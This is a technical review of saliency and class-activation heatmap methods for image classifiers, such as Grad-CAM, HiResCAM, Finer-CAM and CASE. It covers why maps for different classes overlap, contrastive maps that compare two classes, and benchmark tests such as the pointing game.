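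DenseNet's design suggests a less favourable explanation. Each of its convolutional blocks adds a few feature maps to those from earlier layers. In the standard DenseNet-201, the last convolution adds only 32 of the 1,920 feature maps that the class scores depend on. Fewer than 20 active maps could therefore be more than half of that layer's output, and a heatmap from this layer leaves out more than 98% of the features behind the score.

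The normalisation layer contains all 1,920 feature maps, and only a ReLU, average pooling and the class weights follow it. Grad-CAM at this layer therefore comes close to CAM, which divides the score exactly among positions. Grad-CAM failed the test at this layer, where its map accounts for nearly the whole score, but passed where its map accounts for only a small part. Choosing a layer by this test alone would therefore favour the less complete map.

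Williamson and colleagues also trained DenseNet five times from different random starting points on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 categories. Every method passed each time, so luck in training is an unlikely explanation, but these runs don't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the layer.

### Related classes and photographs with one label

The second most probable class is often similar to the first. The first 398 of ImageNet's thousand classes are animals, and a network that recognises one bird will probably give its next-highest score to another. Faithful maps for such a pair should overlap, as with the terrier and the poodle.

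The choice of photographs makes overlap even more likely. Each photograph has one label, and the network classified it correctly, so the runner-up class is usually not in the picture. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the dog map can mark a different object from the cat map. Here there is no second object to mark, and the strongest evidence for the runner-up may well be on the one object present.

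Overlap between the maps of related classes is not always correct, though. In *Rethinking Gradient Weight's Influence over Saliency Map Estimation*, Fahim, Saqib and colleagues (2022) show photographs of an albatross for which the secondary class is the ruddy turnstone, another bird. The Grad-CAM++ maps look similar for both classes and on two networks, while their own method gives maps that differ between the networks. They suspect that the background contributed to the turnstone score, because most of ImageNet's turnstone photographs show a stony shore. If they are right, a faithful turnstone map would mark the stones.

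Williamson and colleagues say that most methods fail "even for semantically distinct categories". Their p-values don't support this, because they pool all pairs of classes and the paper doesn't report how many pairs were related. The printed examples show that the maps for some pairs look alike, but there are too few to establish how often this happens with unrelated classes. Splitting the overlaps by how closely the two classes are related would show whether the claim holds.

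Other experiments suggest that Grad-CAM does better with unrelated classes. Rebuffi and colleagues found that its maps for the most and least probable classes were negatively correlated on VGG16, which is closely related to VGG-19, the network on which it failed the overlap test. In the pointing game on the difficult PASCAL VOC photographs, Grad-CAM's brightest point hit the target in 82.3% of cases with ResNet50 and 74.0% with VGG16, compared with 42.4% for always pointing at the centre.

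PASCAL VOC has only 20 classes, most of them as different as a bottle and a bus. COCO has more classes and busier scenes. On its difficult photographs, *CAMERAS* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues) reports a pointing accuracy of 52.3% for Grad-CAM with ResNet50. This is far better than the 19.5% for pointing at the centre, but Grad-CAM still misses the target almost half the time.

### Feature maps that serve several classes

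We can reproduce the overlap in the two-animal example by adding a third class, "lynx". Its weights are 0.75 for the cat feature, −1 for the dog feature and 0.5 for the fur. The lynx scores 1.0 and ranks second, between the cat at 1.5 and the dog at 0.5.

| Target | CAM, left region (cat) | CAM, right region (dog) | After the ReLU and scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 5 | −2 | (1, 0) |
| Lynx | 4 | −2 | (1, 0) |
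| Dog | −3 | 4 | (0, 1) |

The displayed cat and lynx maps are identical and would fail the overlap test, while the cat and dog maps do not overlap. All three maps are correct in that CAM divides each score exactly. The cat features raise the lynx score, but by less than they raise the cat score, and scaling the maps hides this difference.

Many classes in a trained network can share features in this way. Williamson and colleagues likewise suggest that broadly active, shared features in VGG and ConvNeXt weaken the class-specific signal in the maps.

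ResNet ends in average pooling. Just before that layer, Grad-CAM is the same as CAM, so averaging the gradient cannot cause overlap there. If Williamson and colleagues computed their ResNet maps there (they name the layer only for DenseNet), the overlap reflects where the network finds evidence for each class, at the resolution of its last convolutional layer.

### One weight for a whole feature map

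In networks without average pooling, and at earlier layers of any network, the gradient can vary across positions. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over these positions, so it can produce identical maps for two classes whose gradients differ.

Suppose an early layer has one feature that responds to edges, with a value of 2 on both the cat and the dog. Later layers use the edges on the cat as evidence for the cat and those on the dog as evidence for the dog.

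| | Left region (cat) | Right region (dog) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge feature | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Derivative of the cat score | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Derivative of the dog score | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Grad-CAM, either target | 0.4 | 0.4 | |
| HiResCAM, target cat | 1.2 | −0.4 | |
| HiResCAM, target dog | −0.4 | 1.2 | |

Rebuffi and colleagues attribute Grad-CAM's failure at earlier layers to features that respond to cats and dogs alike. In the pointing game with ResNet50, Grad-CAM did worse at every earlier layer than at the last one. At most of the earlier layers, it found the target less often than always pointing at the centre of the image would.

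HiResCAM separates the classes in this example because it doesn't average the derivatives. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) tested this remedy on a network that could not use part of the image. VGG16 was modified so that its classifier ignored the lowest nine of the 14 rows in the last feature maps, then trained on ImageNet. Convolutions carry information between neighbouring positions, so some pixels below the rows the classifier used still affected those rows. Only the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, had no influence on the scores. The network remained realistic, with the correct class among its top five predictions for 87.0% of images, compared with 90.4% without the restriction.

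Each test image showed two animals of the same class, one above the other, with the lower one in the unused strip. Taimeskhanov and colleagues made 100 of these images by joining pairs of ImageNet photographs and generated another 100 with an image model. They measured the map's strength in the strip as a percentage of its strength over the whole image, where strength is the square root of the sum of squared values. A uniform map would score about 49%.

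| Method | Joined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Every method in the table that applies one weight to a whole feature map marked an animal that could not have affected the score. The two animals belonged to the same class, so the experiment doesn't measure confusion between classes. But the same mechanism could cause a heatmap for "cat" to mark a dog if the dog activates a feature that raises the cat score elsewhere in the image.

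Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that in a simple network with random weights and more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected value is positive wherever the image isn't blank, even in the part that the classifier ignores. This theorem is weaker evidence of a problem in practice than the result from the trained network. Before Grad-CAM's final ReLU, the value at such a position is as likely to be negative as positive, and removing the negative values is enough to make the average positive.

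Removing the averaging doesn't guarantee a method will pass the overlap test. LayerCAM gives each position its own weight, yet it failed on VGG, where averaging could explain the failures of methods that use it. But LayerCAM also drops negative derivatives, and with them evidence against the target, so its result doesn't show whether removing the averaging as HiResCAM does would work. Williamson and colleagues did not test HiResCAM.

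Draelos and Carin compared HiResCAM with Grad-CAM on PASCAL VOC, using versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without average pooling, for which HiResCAM is exact. For most classes, crowd workers judged Grad-CAM's marks to be larger, rounder and more focused on the object. With ResNet-34, Grad-CAM also matched the hand-drawn outlines slightly better, with an average overlap of 31.8% against 29.1% for HiResCAM. Draelos and Carin attribute this to Grad-CAM's tendency to spread beyond the locations the network used. Overlap with an object's outline is therefore a poor standard for choosing between these two methods.

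Jalwana and colleagues object to multiplying position by position because gradients are very sensitive to small changes in the signal. They think averaging protects Grad-CAM from this noise. The objection has some force for earlier layers and for networks with several layers after the convolutions. It doesn't apply to the networks covered by Draelos and Carin's proof, because the derivatives at the last convolutional layer of those networks are fixed weights.

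Fahim and colleagues also attribute the traces of other classes in Grad-CAM maps to averaging. Their method calculates a map with HiResCAM's formula, sets its negative values to zero and multiplies every feature map by the result before applying Grad-CAM. On a network with average pooling, such as the ResNet50 in their experiments, HiResCAM and Grad-CAM produce the same map at the last layer, so the method only squares the Grad-CAM map, apart from smoothing and enlargement. A mark on the dog at 30% of full brightness would drop to 9%, which makes it harder to notice, but the pixels' ranking by brightness stays the same.

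### Coarse grids and wide receptive fields

ResNet's last feature maps have 7 by 7 positions for a 224 by 224 pixel image, so, as Jalwana and colleagues point out, 99.9% of the values in the enlarged heatmap are interpolated. The brightest 5% of the pixels, which decide the overlap test, cover an area of about two and a half grid cells. If the model uses a bird's beak for one class and its eye for another, both maps may peak in the same cell, and enlargement can't separate them.

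A cell's receptive field is the patch of pixels that can influence it. For the last layer of ResNet-50, this patch is in theory larger than the whole image. Pixels near the centre of the patch normally have the most influence, but a cell over the cat can still contain information about a dog beside it.

The experiment with the unused strip shows the effect of wide receptive fields on HiResCAM. Its maps were blank over the bottom 61% of the image, although only the bottom 24% had no influence on the score. Pixels in the remaining 37% could affect the score through the feature-map rows above them, but the map did not mark their influence separately.

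CAMERAS, a method by Jalwana and colleagues, addresses the coarse grid by feeding the network enlarged copies of the image, up to about 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. It averages the feature maps and the gradients over all sizes, then multiplies the two averages position by position. The table shows the percentage of hits in the pointing game.

| Network and method | PASCAL VOC, all | PASCAL VOC, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
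|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, Grad-CAM | 90.4 | 82.3 | 57.3 | 52.3 |
| ResNet50, CAMERAS | 94.2 | 88.8 | 69.9 | 66.4 |
| VGG16, Grad-CAM | 86.6 | 74.0 | 54.2 | 49.0 |
| VGG16, CAMERAS | 86.2 | 76.2 | 55.4 | 50.7 |

The improvement is large for ResNet50 and small for VGG16. Jalwana and colleagues attribute this to ResNet being the better classifier. Grid size may be a better explanation, since VGG16 already has 14 by 14 positions. ResNet's average pooling makes the gradient the same at every position, so multiplying position by position can't have produced its improvement. The improvement probably came from the enlarged copies, which give the last layer more positions and make each receptive field smaller relative to the objects. Coarse resolution therefore seems to cause some of Grad-CAM's marks on the wrong object, at least in ResNet.

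### Attention maps in vision transformers

A vision transformer divides the image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers, called a token, instead of using convolutional feature maps of this kind. ViT-B/16, a common model, uses 196 patch tokens plus a classification token, from which it computes the class scores. In each layer, attention mixes information between tokens. Many people use the classification token's attention weights as a heatmap.

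*A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (2026) describes the calculation. Each layer computes a "query" and a "key" from every token. To get a patch's weight, the layer takes the dot product of the classification token's query with the patch's key, then applies scaling and a softmax. Several units in the layer, called heads, do this in parallel, and each produces one map.

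The target class plays no part in this calculation. Each head in each layer has one attention map per image, whether we want to explain "cat" or "dog", so the maps for the two classes would overlap completely in the overlap test. The softmax also makes the weights add up to one, so some patches receive attention even if nothing in the image supports the class a reader has in mind.

Raw attention maps can still outline objects well. *Know Your Attention Maps* (2025) notes that Caron and colleagues obtained object outlines from transformers trained without labels. Such a network has no class scores, so a neat outline in an attention map is not evidence about any class. The paper also notes that Darcet and colleagues found artefacts in the attention maps of transformers trained with and without labels, and removed them by adding extra tokens called registers. The cleaner maps still don't depend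 on a target class.

Other methods use gradients to make the map depend on the target class. *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging* (2025) compares the raw attention of ViT-B/16 with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients from the selected class. It also includes a method by Chefer. Chefer argued that attention weights alone are not a sufficient explanation because they reflect only queries and keys and ignore the network's other components.

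For transformers, "Grad-CAM" can refer to several methods. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) lists versions that use patch tokens, attention matrices, attention outputs or the activations of other layers. If the class scores depend only on the classification token, the patch tokens after the last attention step no longer affect any score, so their gradients are zero for every class and a map computed from them would be blank.

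Earlier layers avoid this problem, but even there attention has already mixed information from distant patches, so a token may no longer represent only its own part of the image. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) treated the outputs of a late attention block as feature maps and computed Grad-CAM maps of 16 by 16 positions from them. Good maps were rare, and the block that produced a spatially coherent one varied from image to image.

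## Contrastive maps, which explain one class against another

An image classifier predicts the class with the highest score, so its decision depends on the differences between scores, not on any single score. A map of one score can therefore leave out what decided the prediction. When we added a lynx to the two-animal example, the displayed maps for the cat and the lynx were identical, although the network gave the cat a higher score.

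Contrastive maps explain why a model predicted one class rather than another. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) phrases this question as "Why P, rather than Q?". Grad-CAM addresses only "Why P?".

### The same shift in every score

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add the same function g of the image x to the score of every class:

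S′_c(x) = S_c(x) + g(x)

Adding the same function g(x) to every class score multiplies every exponential in the softmax by exp(g(x)), and the factor cancels. The probabilities don't change for any image, so neither do the predictions or the training loss. But the gradient of every class score changes by ∇g(x), so someone could choose g to make the gradient map for every class show almost any pattern. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual scores and their gradients "are meaningless on their own".

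The same is true of CAM. In the two-animal example, suppose we raise the weight of the fur feature from 0.5 to 2.5 in both class scores.

| | Cat score | Dog score | Probability of cat | CAM for the cat (left, right) | CAM for the dog (left, right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5 | 0.5 | 73% | (5, −2) | (−3, 4) |
| Fur weight raised by 2 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 73% | (9, 2) | (1, 8) |

The two networks give the same probabilities for every possible image, but after Grad-CAM's final ReLU, the first network's cat map leaves the dog blank and the second's shows it at 22% of the cat's brightness. Both maps correctly describe the cat score, because in the second network the dog's fur raises that score by more than its dog features lower it. The fur raises the dog score just as much, so the mark on the dog gives no information about how the network chooses between the two animals.

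*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on a VGG19 network altered to change its scores without changing its probabilities. Heatmaps of the altered network's scores highlighted the upper left corner of the image regardless of the predicted class, while heatmaps of its probabilities did not change.

That network was sabotaged on purpose. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) warns that two ordinary training runs could also produce networks with the same outputs and very different score gradients. This is possible, but a large shift across all classes is probably rare, because the derivatives of the usual training loss with respect to the class scores add up to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes the sum of the class weights in the last layer, and that sum starts out small.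 Nothing comparable limits what a few similar classes, such as cat and lynx, have in common.

Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that gradient maps usually look sensible, even though they needn't, because the score of a class can also measure how typical an image is of that class. The gradient then shows how to make the image more typical. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 to make the score a better measure of typicality, and report clearer and more explanatory gradients, though accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. If they are right, a gradient map for "cat" partly reflects what cats look like, and not only what the network uses to tell them from dogs.

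### The gradient of the log-probability

We can remove the common shift by explaining the probability. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

log P_c = S_c − log Σ_j exp(S_j)

and its gradient is

∇log P_c = ∇S_c − Σ_j P_j ∇S_j

This is the gradient of the target's score minus the average gradient of all classes, weighted by their probabilities. A common shift adds ∇g to both terms and cancels. The average includes the target itself, and separating it out gives

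∇log P_c = (1 − P_c) × [∇S_c − Σ_s a_s ∇S_s]

where s runs over the other classes and a_s = P_s / (1 − P_c) is class s's share of the probability that the target doesn't have. The gradient of the probability itself is this expression multiplied by P_c, so it produces the same map once software has scaled it for display.

Other classes enter this map by construction. With only two classes, the expression in square brackets is simply the difference between the two gradients. Multiplying by the pixel values and adding up each region of the two-animal example gives:

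| | Left region (cat) | Right region (dog) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the cat score | 2.5 | −1.0 | 1.5 |
| Contribution to the dog score | −1.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Difference | 4.0 | −3.0 | 1.0 |

The fur adds 0.5 to both scores in each region, so it cancels when the dog score is subtracted from the cat score. The dog features lower the cat score by 1.5 and raise the dog score by 1.5, so they contribute −3 to the difference. Ignoring signs, the dog's mark has grown from 40% to 75% of the cat's. This is correct, because the dog is the only evidence against the cat class, and a contrastive map that left it blank would omit half of the comparison.

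Simonyan and colleagues preferred class scores to probabilities because a class's probability can rise when only the scores of other classes fall. This isn't a drawback when asking why a model answered "cat" rather than "dog", since evidence against "dog" is a reason to answer "cat".

A map can be contrastive without anyone intending it. Wang and Wang (2022) point out in *Why Not Other Classes?* that a two-class classifier can have a single output, which a sigmoid function turns into the probability of one class. That output already acts as the difference between two scores, so Grad-CAM gives a contrastive map for a cat-or-dog network with one output but not for one with two.

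Users also don't always know which quantity their software explains. PyTorch classifiers usually output scores, without a softmax. According to Wang and Wang, popular tools therefore apply integrated gradients to scores, although its inventors intended it for probabilities. In the benchmark from *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), CAM-based methods tended to do better when they explained probabilities, while integration-based methods did better with scores. Scores also gave better localisation for gradient-based and integration-based methods. Wang and Wang likewise found that maps of scores locate objects better, as we would expect if a contrast removes the parts of an object that several classes share.

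### Weighting the other classes by their probability

Let φ_c be any map for class c that keeps its signs, and let C be the number of classes. Wang and Wang compare three ways of setting the target against the rest:

- Mean contrast: φ_c − (1/(C − 1)) Σ_s φ_s
- Max contrast: φ_c − φ_m, where m is the highest-scoring class other than the target
- Weighted contrast: φ_c − Σ_s a_s φ_s

The first explains why the network chose this class over the average class, and the second why it chose this class over the strongest rival. The third is Wang and Wang's own method, which uses the weights a_s from the log-probability. They prove that, for the gradient, gradient times input and Grad-CAM without its ReLU, this method is equivalent to starting the backward pass from the target's probability instead of its score. One backward pass is therefore enough, even with a thousand classes.

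On photographs of 200 bird species, the mean contrast looked almost the same as ordinary Grad-CAM. Wang and Wang explain that the other 199 maps largely cancel and that dividing by 199 shrinks what is left. The zero-sum property of training is another reason to expect this. If the weights of all classes add up to about zero, the other classes' weights add up to about minus the target's, so subtracting their average only strengthens the original map by about 1/199. The max contrast maps for the two leading classes are always exact negatives of each other and contain nothing about the third class.

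To test the weighted contrast, Wang and Wang kept only the area of each photograph that the map marked positive, or only the area it marked negative, and blurred the rest. They used photographs in which the second most probable class had a probability above 10%, and measured each of the top two classes' share of their combined probability. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* repeated the experiment with its own code. The table gives the results for Grad-CAM on VGG-16, with the repetition in the last two columns.

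| Class and area kept | Share before blurring | Grad-CAM | Weighted contrast | Grad-CAM, repeated | Weighted contrast, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top class, positive area | 0.71 | 0.752 | 0.845 | 0.747 | 0.858 |
| Top class, negative area | 0.71 | 0.440 | 0.248 | 0.428 | 0.271 |
| Second class, positive area | 0.29 | 0.406 | 0.776 | 0.461 | 0.759 |
| Second class, negative area | 0.29 | 0.418 | 0.137 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

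In the original experiment, the second class's share rose about as much with its negative Grad-CAM area as with its positive one. Blurring destroys information, so it probably moves any share towards one half, and the Grad-CAM map seems to have had little effect beyond that. The positive area of the weighted contrast raised the second class's share to 0.776, which reversed the order of the two classes. For one seabird photograph, the network gave the black-footed albatross a probability of 22%. Blurring the negative area of the albatross's Grad-CAM map reduced this to below 5%, whereas blurring the negative area of the contrastive map raised it to 83.5%.

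A second experiment, on nine networks, changed the pixels of ImageNet photographs very slightly in the direction given by each gradient map. The weighted contrast raised the target's probability and the network's accuracy the most, although the plain gradient raised the target's score more. The reproducibility review confirmed the pattern and called such results very expected. A map of the probability should be better at finding what changes the probability, so these experiments can't show that such a map is the better explanation for other purposes.

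The review also found that the contrastive and ordinary maps looked the same when the second class had a probability below 10%, a case that Wang and Wang's selection excluded. In such photographs many classes share the little probability that remains, and their maps tend to cancel, as in the mean contrast. A user who wants to know why the network confidently chose the wrong species would do better to contrast that species specifically with the correct one.

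### Contrasts for positive backward rules

Two older methods use contrast to repair rules that pass back only positive relevance and therefore produce nearly the same map for every class. The first starts from excitation backpropagation. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) treats the relevance of a neuron as its probability of winning a competition among the neurons that feed the layer above. The contrastive version changes only the last fully connected layer. As Sixt and colleagues write it, the relevance below that layer is

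R = (Z⁺ − N⁺) m_c

Here m_c selects the target class, Z⁺ contains the usual positive fractions, and N⁺ contains the fractions we get after reversing the sign of every weight. *Excitation Backprop for RNNs* (2017) describes the effect as cancelling the winners common to both.

For the cat in the two-animal example, the positive contributions are 2 from the cat feature and 1 from the fur, so Z⁺ gives (2/3, 0, 1/3) for cat, dog and fur. With the signs reversed, only the dog feature contributes, which gives (0, 1, 0). Subtracting the second from the first gives (2/3, −1, 1/3). Passing this down to the two regions gives 0.83 for the cat and −0.83 for the dog. The fur doesn't cancel because this method contrasts the cat with the absence of a cat and doesn't use the dog score.

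Contrastive LRP does look at the other scores. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) gives its starting relevance as

R_c = S_c for the target, and R_s = −S_c / (C − 1) for each other class

The penalties together equal the target's relevance. After the backward pass, the method sets negative values to zero. Its map is meant to show why the network chose the target over all the other classes, each counted equally. (In the version that Sixt and colleagues analyse, the second map starts from the other classes' own scores, and each map is divided by its sum before the subtraction.)

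*Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018), which introduced the method, shows a photograph of a zebra and an African elephant. Ordinary LRP marked both animals for both classes, while the contrastive maps marked only the animal whose class was being explained. The paper notes that the maps are not necessarily meaningful for every class. Counting all classes equally can also make the method mark the wrong input, as the 2019 paper on softmax gradients shows with a small network. In that example, the penalties from two other classes cancel the relevance of the right input, and the method marks a different one. The 2019 paper instead starts from the gradient of the softmax, so that classes with a higher probability receive larger penalties.

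Sixt and colleagues object that neither contrast stops a long product of non-negative matrices from converging towards rank 1, which causes the similarity. With the matrix A used earlier, subtracting one class's vector from the other's leaves (0.037, −0.037) after three multiplications and a difference of about 0.0005 in size after seven. Software scales both differences to (1, −1), so both look like a perfect separation.

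When Sixt and colleagues subtracted one of the Persian cat and spaniel maps from the other, almost nothing was left, and they report that contrastive LRP gives similar results. With more than two positions, the remainder tends to be the pattern that fades second most slowly, which also depends little on the classes. They acknowledge that contrastive excitation backpropagation makes the map more class-sensitive, but expect additional fully connected layers to make it insensitive again.

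The zebra and elephant example is consistent with this, because convolutional layers converge only partly across positions. The two LRP maps can still differ slightly in where they are strongest, and subtracting one from the other amplifies that difference. The marks may then fall on the right animal even though their fine detail contains no information about the class.

### Finer-CAM

Grad-CAM has trouble separating similar classes because it marks features they share. *Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two birds, the blue grosbeak and the grandala. They differ mainly in their wings, but both have blue bodies, so the Grad-CAM maps for the two classes are nearly identical on a photograph of a grosbeak.

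Finer-CAM replaces the target's score with a difference between two scores before it computes the weights of the feature maps. If α_k,c is the Grad-CAM weight of feature map k for class c, the new weight for c against class d is

α_k,c − γ × α_k,d

γ sets the strength of the comparison. At γ = 0 the method is Grad-CAM, and at γ = 1 it explains why class c scored higher than class d. By default, Zhang and colleagues set γ to 0.6 and average the results for the three most similar classes, then apply the ReLU. The method doesn't need a photograph of the other class, because the comparison uses only the network's weights. When the method compared the grosbeak with the grandala, the highlighted area moved to the wings.

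Subtracting two finished heatmaps differs from subtracting the class weights before making the map. In the two-animal example, the cat and lynx maps are both (1, 0) after ReLU and scaling, so their difference is blank. Subtracting the weights first gives (1, 0), which correctly shows that the cat features favour the cat over the lynx. Zhang and colleagues found that subtracting heatmaps directly also produced noisier pictures.

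The evaluation covered the 5% of pixels that each map marked most strongly and measured how much more the target's probability fell than that of the most similar class. This relative drop rose from 0.174 with Grad-CAM to 0.192 with Finer-CAM on a collection of 525 bird species, from 0.101 to 0.112 on the 200 species of CUB-200, and from 0.055 to 0.060 on car models. The improvement was consistent but small, and the test favours Finer-CAM because it measures the same difference between classes that the method computes. An older test, which removes pixels progressively and tracks only the target's probability, showed almost no difference between the two methods.

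### CASE and its projection

Williamson and colleagues decide how much to subtract in a different way. Their method, CASE, has five steps:

1. On held-out photographs, find the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target.
2. Compute the gradient u of the target's score at the last convolutional layer, and the average gradient v of the three confused classes.
3. Remove from u everything that points in the direction of v.
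4. Use the remainder to weight the feature maps and add them up.
5. Set negative values to zero and enlarge the map.

The third step is a projection:

u⊥ = u − (u · v / |v|²) × v

The remainder is perpendicular to v, so CASE shows which features would raise the target's score without changing the average score of the confused classes, at least for small changes.

That differs from explaining why one class beat another. The table shows the cat maps from three methods in the two-animal example, before any ReLU. It gives them first for the original network, then for the network with the fur weight raised by 2 in all three scores. Each comparison uses a single class, and Finer-CAM uses γ = 0.6.

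| Method and comparison class | Original (left, right) | Fur weight raised (left, right) |
|---|---|---|
| Full difference, against the dog | (8, −6) | (8, −6) |
| Finer-CAM, against the dog | (6.8, −4.4) | (8.4, −2.8) |
| CASE, against the dog | (2.67, 1.11) | (8.48, −2.12) |
| Full difference, against the lynx | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Finer-CAM, against the lynx | (2.6, −0.8) | (4.2, 0.8) |
| CASE, against the lynx | (0.59, 0.21) | (0.81, −0.05) |

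Only the full difference between the two class scores removes the common shift completely. Finer-CAM removes 60% of it at the default strength, and the remaining 40% is enough to make the dog appear in the map of the cat against the lynx. With CASE, the amount removed depends on the weights.

For the original network, CASE's map of the cat against the dog also marks the dog. The weights of these two classes point in largely opposite directions, so u · v is negative and the projection adds part of the dog's weights instead of subtracting them. This weakens the features that separate the animals and strengthens the fur feature they share. The problem is probably less common in practice, because classes that a network confuses are likely to have similar gradients.

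Another risk is that very little remains after the projection if u and v point in almost the same direction. Williamson and colleagues checked 4,774 maps and found none in which the remainder was below 0.01% of the original gradient. But a remainder of 1% would have passed this check, and scaling would have made the resulting map look as strong as any other.

CASE does well in the overlap test, but a method that pushes similar classes apart will tend to pass a test that compares the two leading classes, whether or not its maps are faithful. Suppose two classes have gradients with a cosine of 0.9, and each is the other's only comparison class. After both projections, the cosine is exactly −0.9. The more alike the two classes are, the further the projection pushes their weights apart. The reversal won't be exact in CASE, because it averages three confused classes and the second prediction for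 a photograph need not be one of them.

Williamson and colleagues therefore ran a second test, covering the brightest 5% of pixels and measuring how far the probability of the predicted class fell. The table gives the average fall in percentage points.

| Method | ConvNeXt-Large | DenseNet-201 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASE | 20.52 | 11.63 | 14.11 | 13.17 |
| Grad-CAM | 19.19 | 11.31 | 13.60 | 13.28 |
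| Grad-CAM++ | 18.72 | 12.44 | 13.95 | 10.20 |
| LayerCAM | 16.86 | 12.48 | 14.05 | 15.39 |
| Ablation-CAM | 16.96 | 11.40 | 13.39 | 13.54 |
| Score-CAM | 20.59 | 12.48 | 13.49 | 14.73 |

On ConvNeXt, CASE did significantly better than LayerCAM and Ablation-CAM. On DenseNet and ResNet, no method differed significantly from CASE. On VGG, Williamson and colleagues write that the ordinary methods Grad-CAM++, LayerCAM and Score-CAM caused significantly larger falls than CASE. Their figures support this for LayerCAM and Score-CAM, but show a significantly smaller fall for Grad-CAM++.

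On this test, CASE did not differ significantly from plain Grad-CAM for any of the four networks, so the projection had no clear effect. Williamson and colleagues suggest that features unique to a class may affect the network's confidence less than strong features that several classes share. This is plausible when confidence is measured by log-probability, because covering a bird's feathers may not change the choice between two species, but it lets every class that isn't a bird gain probability.

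### Which class to compare with

A contrastive map depends on the comparison class as much as on the target. In a photograph used by Zhang and colleagues, Grad-CAM highlighted the yellow neck and chest of an Andean siskin, a small bird. The three most similar classes also have yellow bodies. Finer-CAM highlighted the siskin's wing when comparing it against the Patagonian sierra finch, its head against the canary, and its back against the bananaquit. None of these maps is more correct than the others, since each explains a different comparison.

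On the 525 bird species, the relative drop was 0.198 when Finer-CAM compared the target with the network's second prediction, 0.178 with the third and 0.174 with the fourth. Grad-CAM, which makes no comparison, also scored 0.174. Averaging over several classes gave 0.192. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the test favours the second prediction, because it measures the drop against the most similar class. For CASE, Williamson and colleagues tried one, three, five and ten confused classes and found little change in overlap or confidence. Those results are averages over many photographs, so individual maps may have changed more.

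Comparing a class with only one other can also hide the influence of a third. In a photograph that VGG-16 classified as a groove-billed ani, Wang and Wang found that the bird's head supported both the ani and the third-placed class, the shiny cowbird. The weighted contrast showed that the head supported the cowbird more than the ani. The max contrast did not show this because it compared the ani only with the second-placed class.

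In the two-animal example, the dog counts strongly against "cat" when we compare "cat" with "dog" (−6), but it has no effect when we compare "cat" with "lynx" (0), because it lowers both scores equally. If we change the dog feature's weight in the lynx score from −1 to −1.5, the map of "cat" against "lynx" becomes (1, 1.5). The brightest mark in a map for "cat" is now on the dog, which is correct because the dog lowers the lynx score more than it lowers the cat score.

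## Experiments in which the right region is known

When a heatmap marks another class's object in an ordinary photograph, we can't tell whether the mark is an error, because the network may have used that object. Researchers have therefore built tests in which they know more about what the network uses. The tests below are ordered roughly from least to most control, although the last ones control the training data instead of the network.

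### The pointing game

In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its brightest point lies on an object of the target class or within 15 pixels of it. The only control is the choice of photographs. The difficult PASCAL VOC photographs always contain another class, so a map that finds objects regardless of class will often miss. The table gives the percentage of hits that Rebuffi and colleagues report for these photographs, averaged over classes.

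| Method | ResNet50 | Best layer in ResNet50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 82.3 | last of four groups | 74.0 |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 82.2 | last | 67.0 |
| Gradient times activation | 81.9 | last | 74.5 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 71.5 | last | 57.8 |
| Gradient, largest magnitude | 70.3 | second | 66.4 |
| Guided backpropagation | 67.9 | third | 53.0 |
| Centre of the image | 42.4 | | 42.4 |

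Each figure comes from the method's best layer, so the gradient's 70.3% doesn't describe its pixel-level maps. At the last group of layers, gradient times activation does about as well as Grad-CAM, so the choice of layer seems to matter more than the method's family.

Guided backpropagation's score on VGG16 shows how much a method can gain without separating the classes. It scored best at the input layer, where its maps hardly change with the class. A map that is the same for every class has only one brightest point, which can't fall in two objects' boxes unless they overlap. Guided backpropagation still scored more than 10 points higher than always choosing the centre of the image, presumably because its brightest point often fell on an object and that object was sometimes the target.

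The game also considers only the brightest point. If a cat map peaks on the cat and marks the dog at 95% of that brightness, it counts as a hit. The main objection is that a map scores a hit for finding the object whether or not the network used it. If a network recognised boats by the water around them, a faithful map would peak on the water and count as a miss. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) therefore classifies the game as a measure of plausibility, meaning agreement with human annotations.

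### Repeating the game at equal resolution

Recent benchmarks suggest that part of the activation-based methods' lead comes from how the pointing game counts hits. Quantus, a widely used software library, counts a hit if any pixel with the map's maximum value lies on the object. In the two-animal example, the gradient heatmap has the same maximum on both animals, so it would score a hit for the cat and another for the dog.

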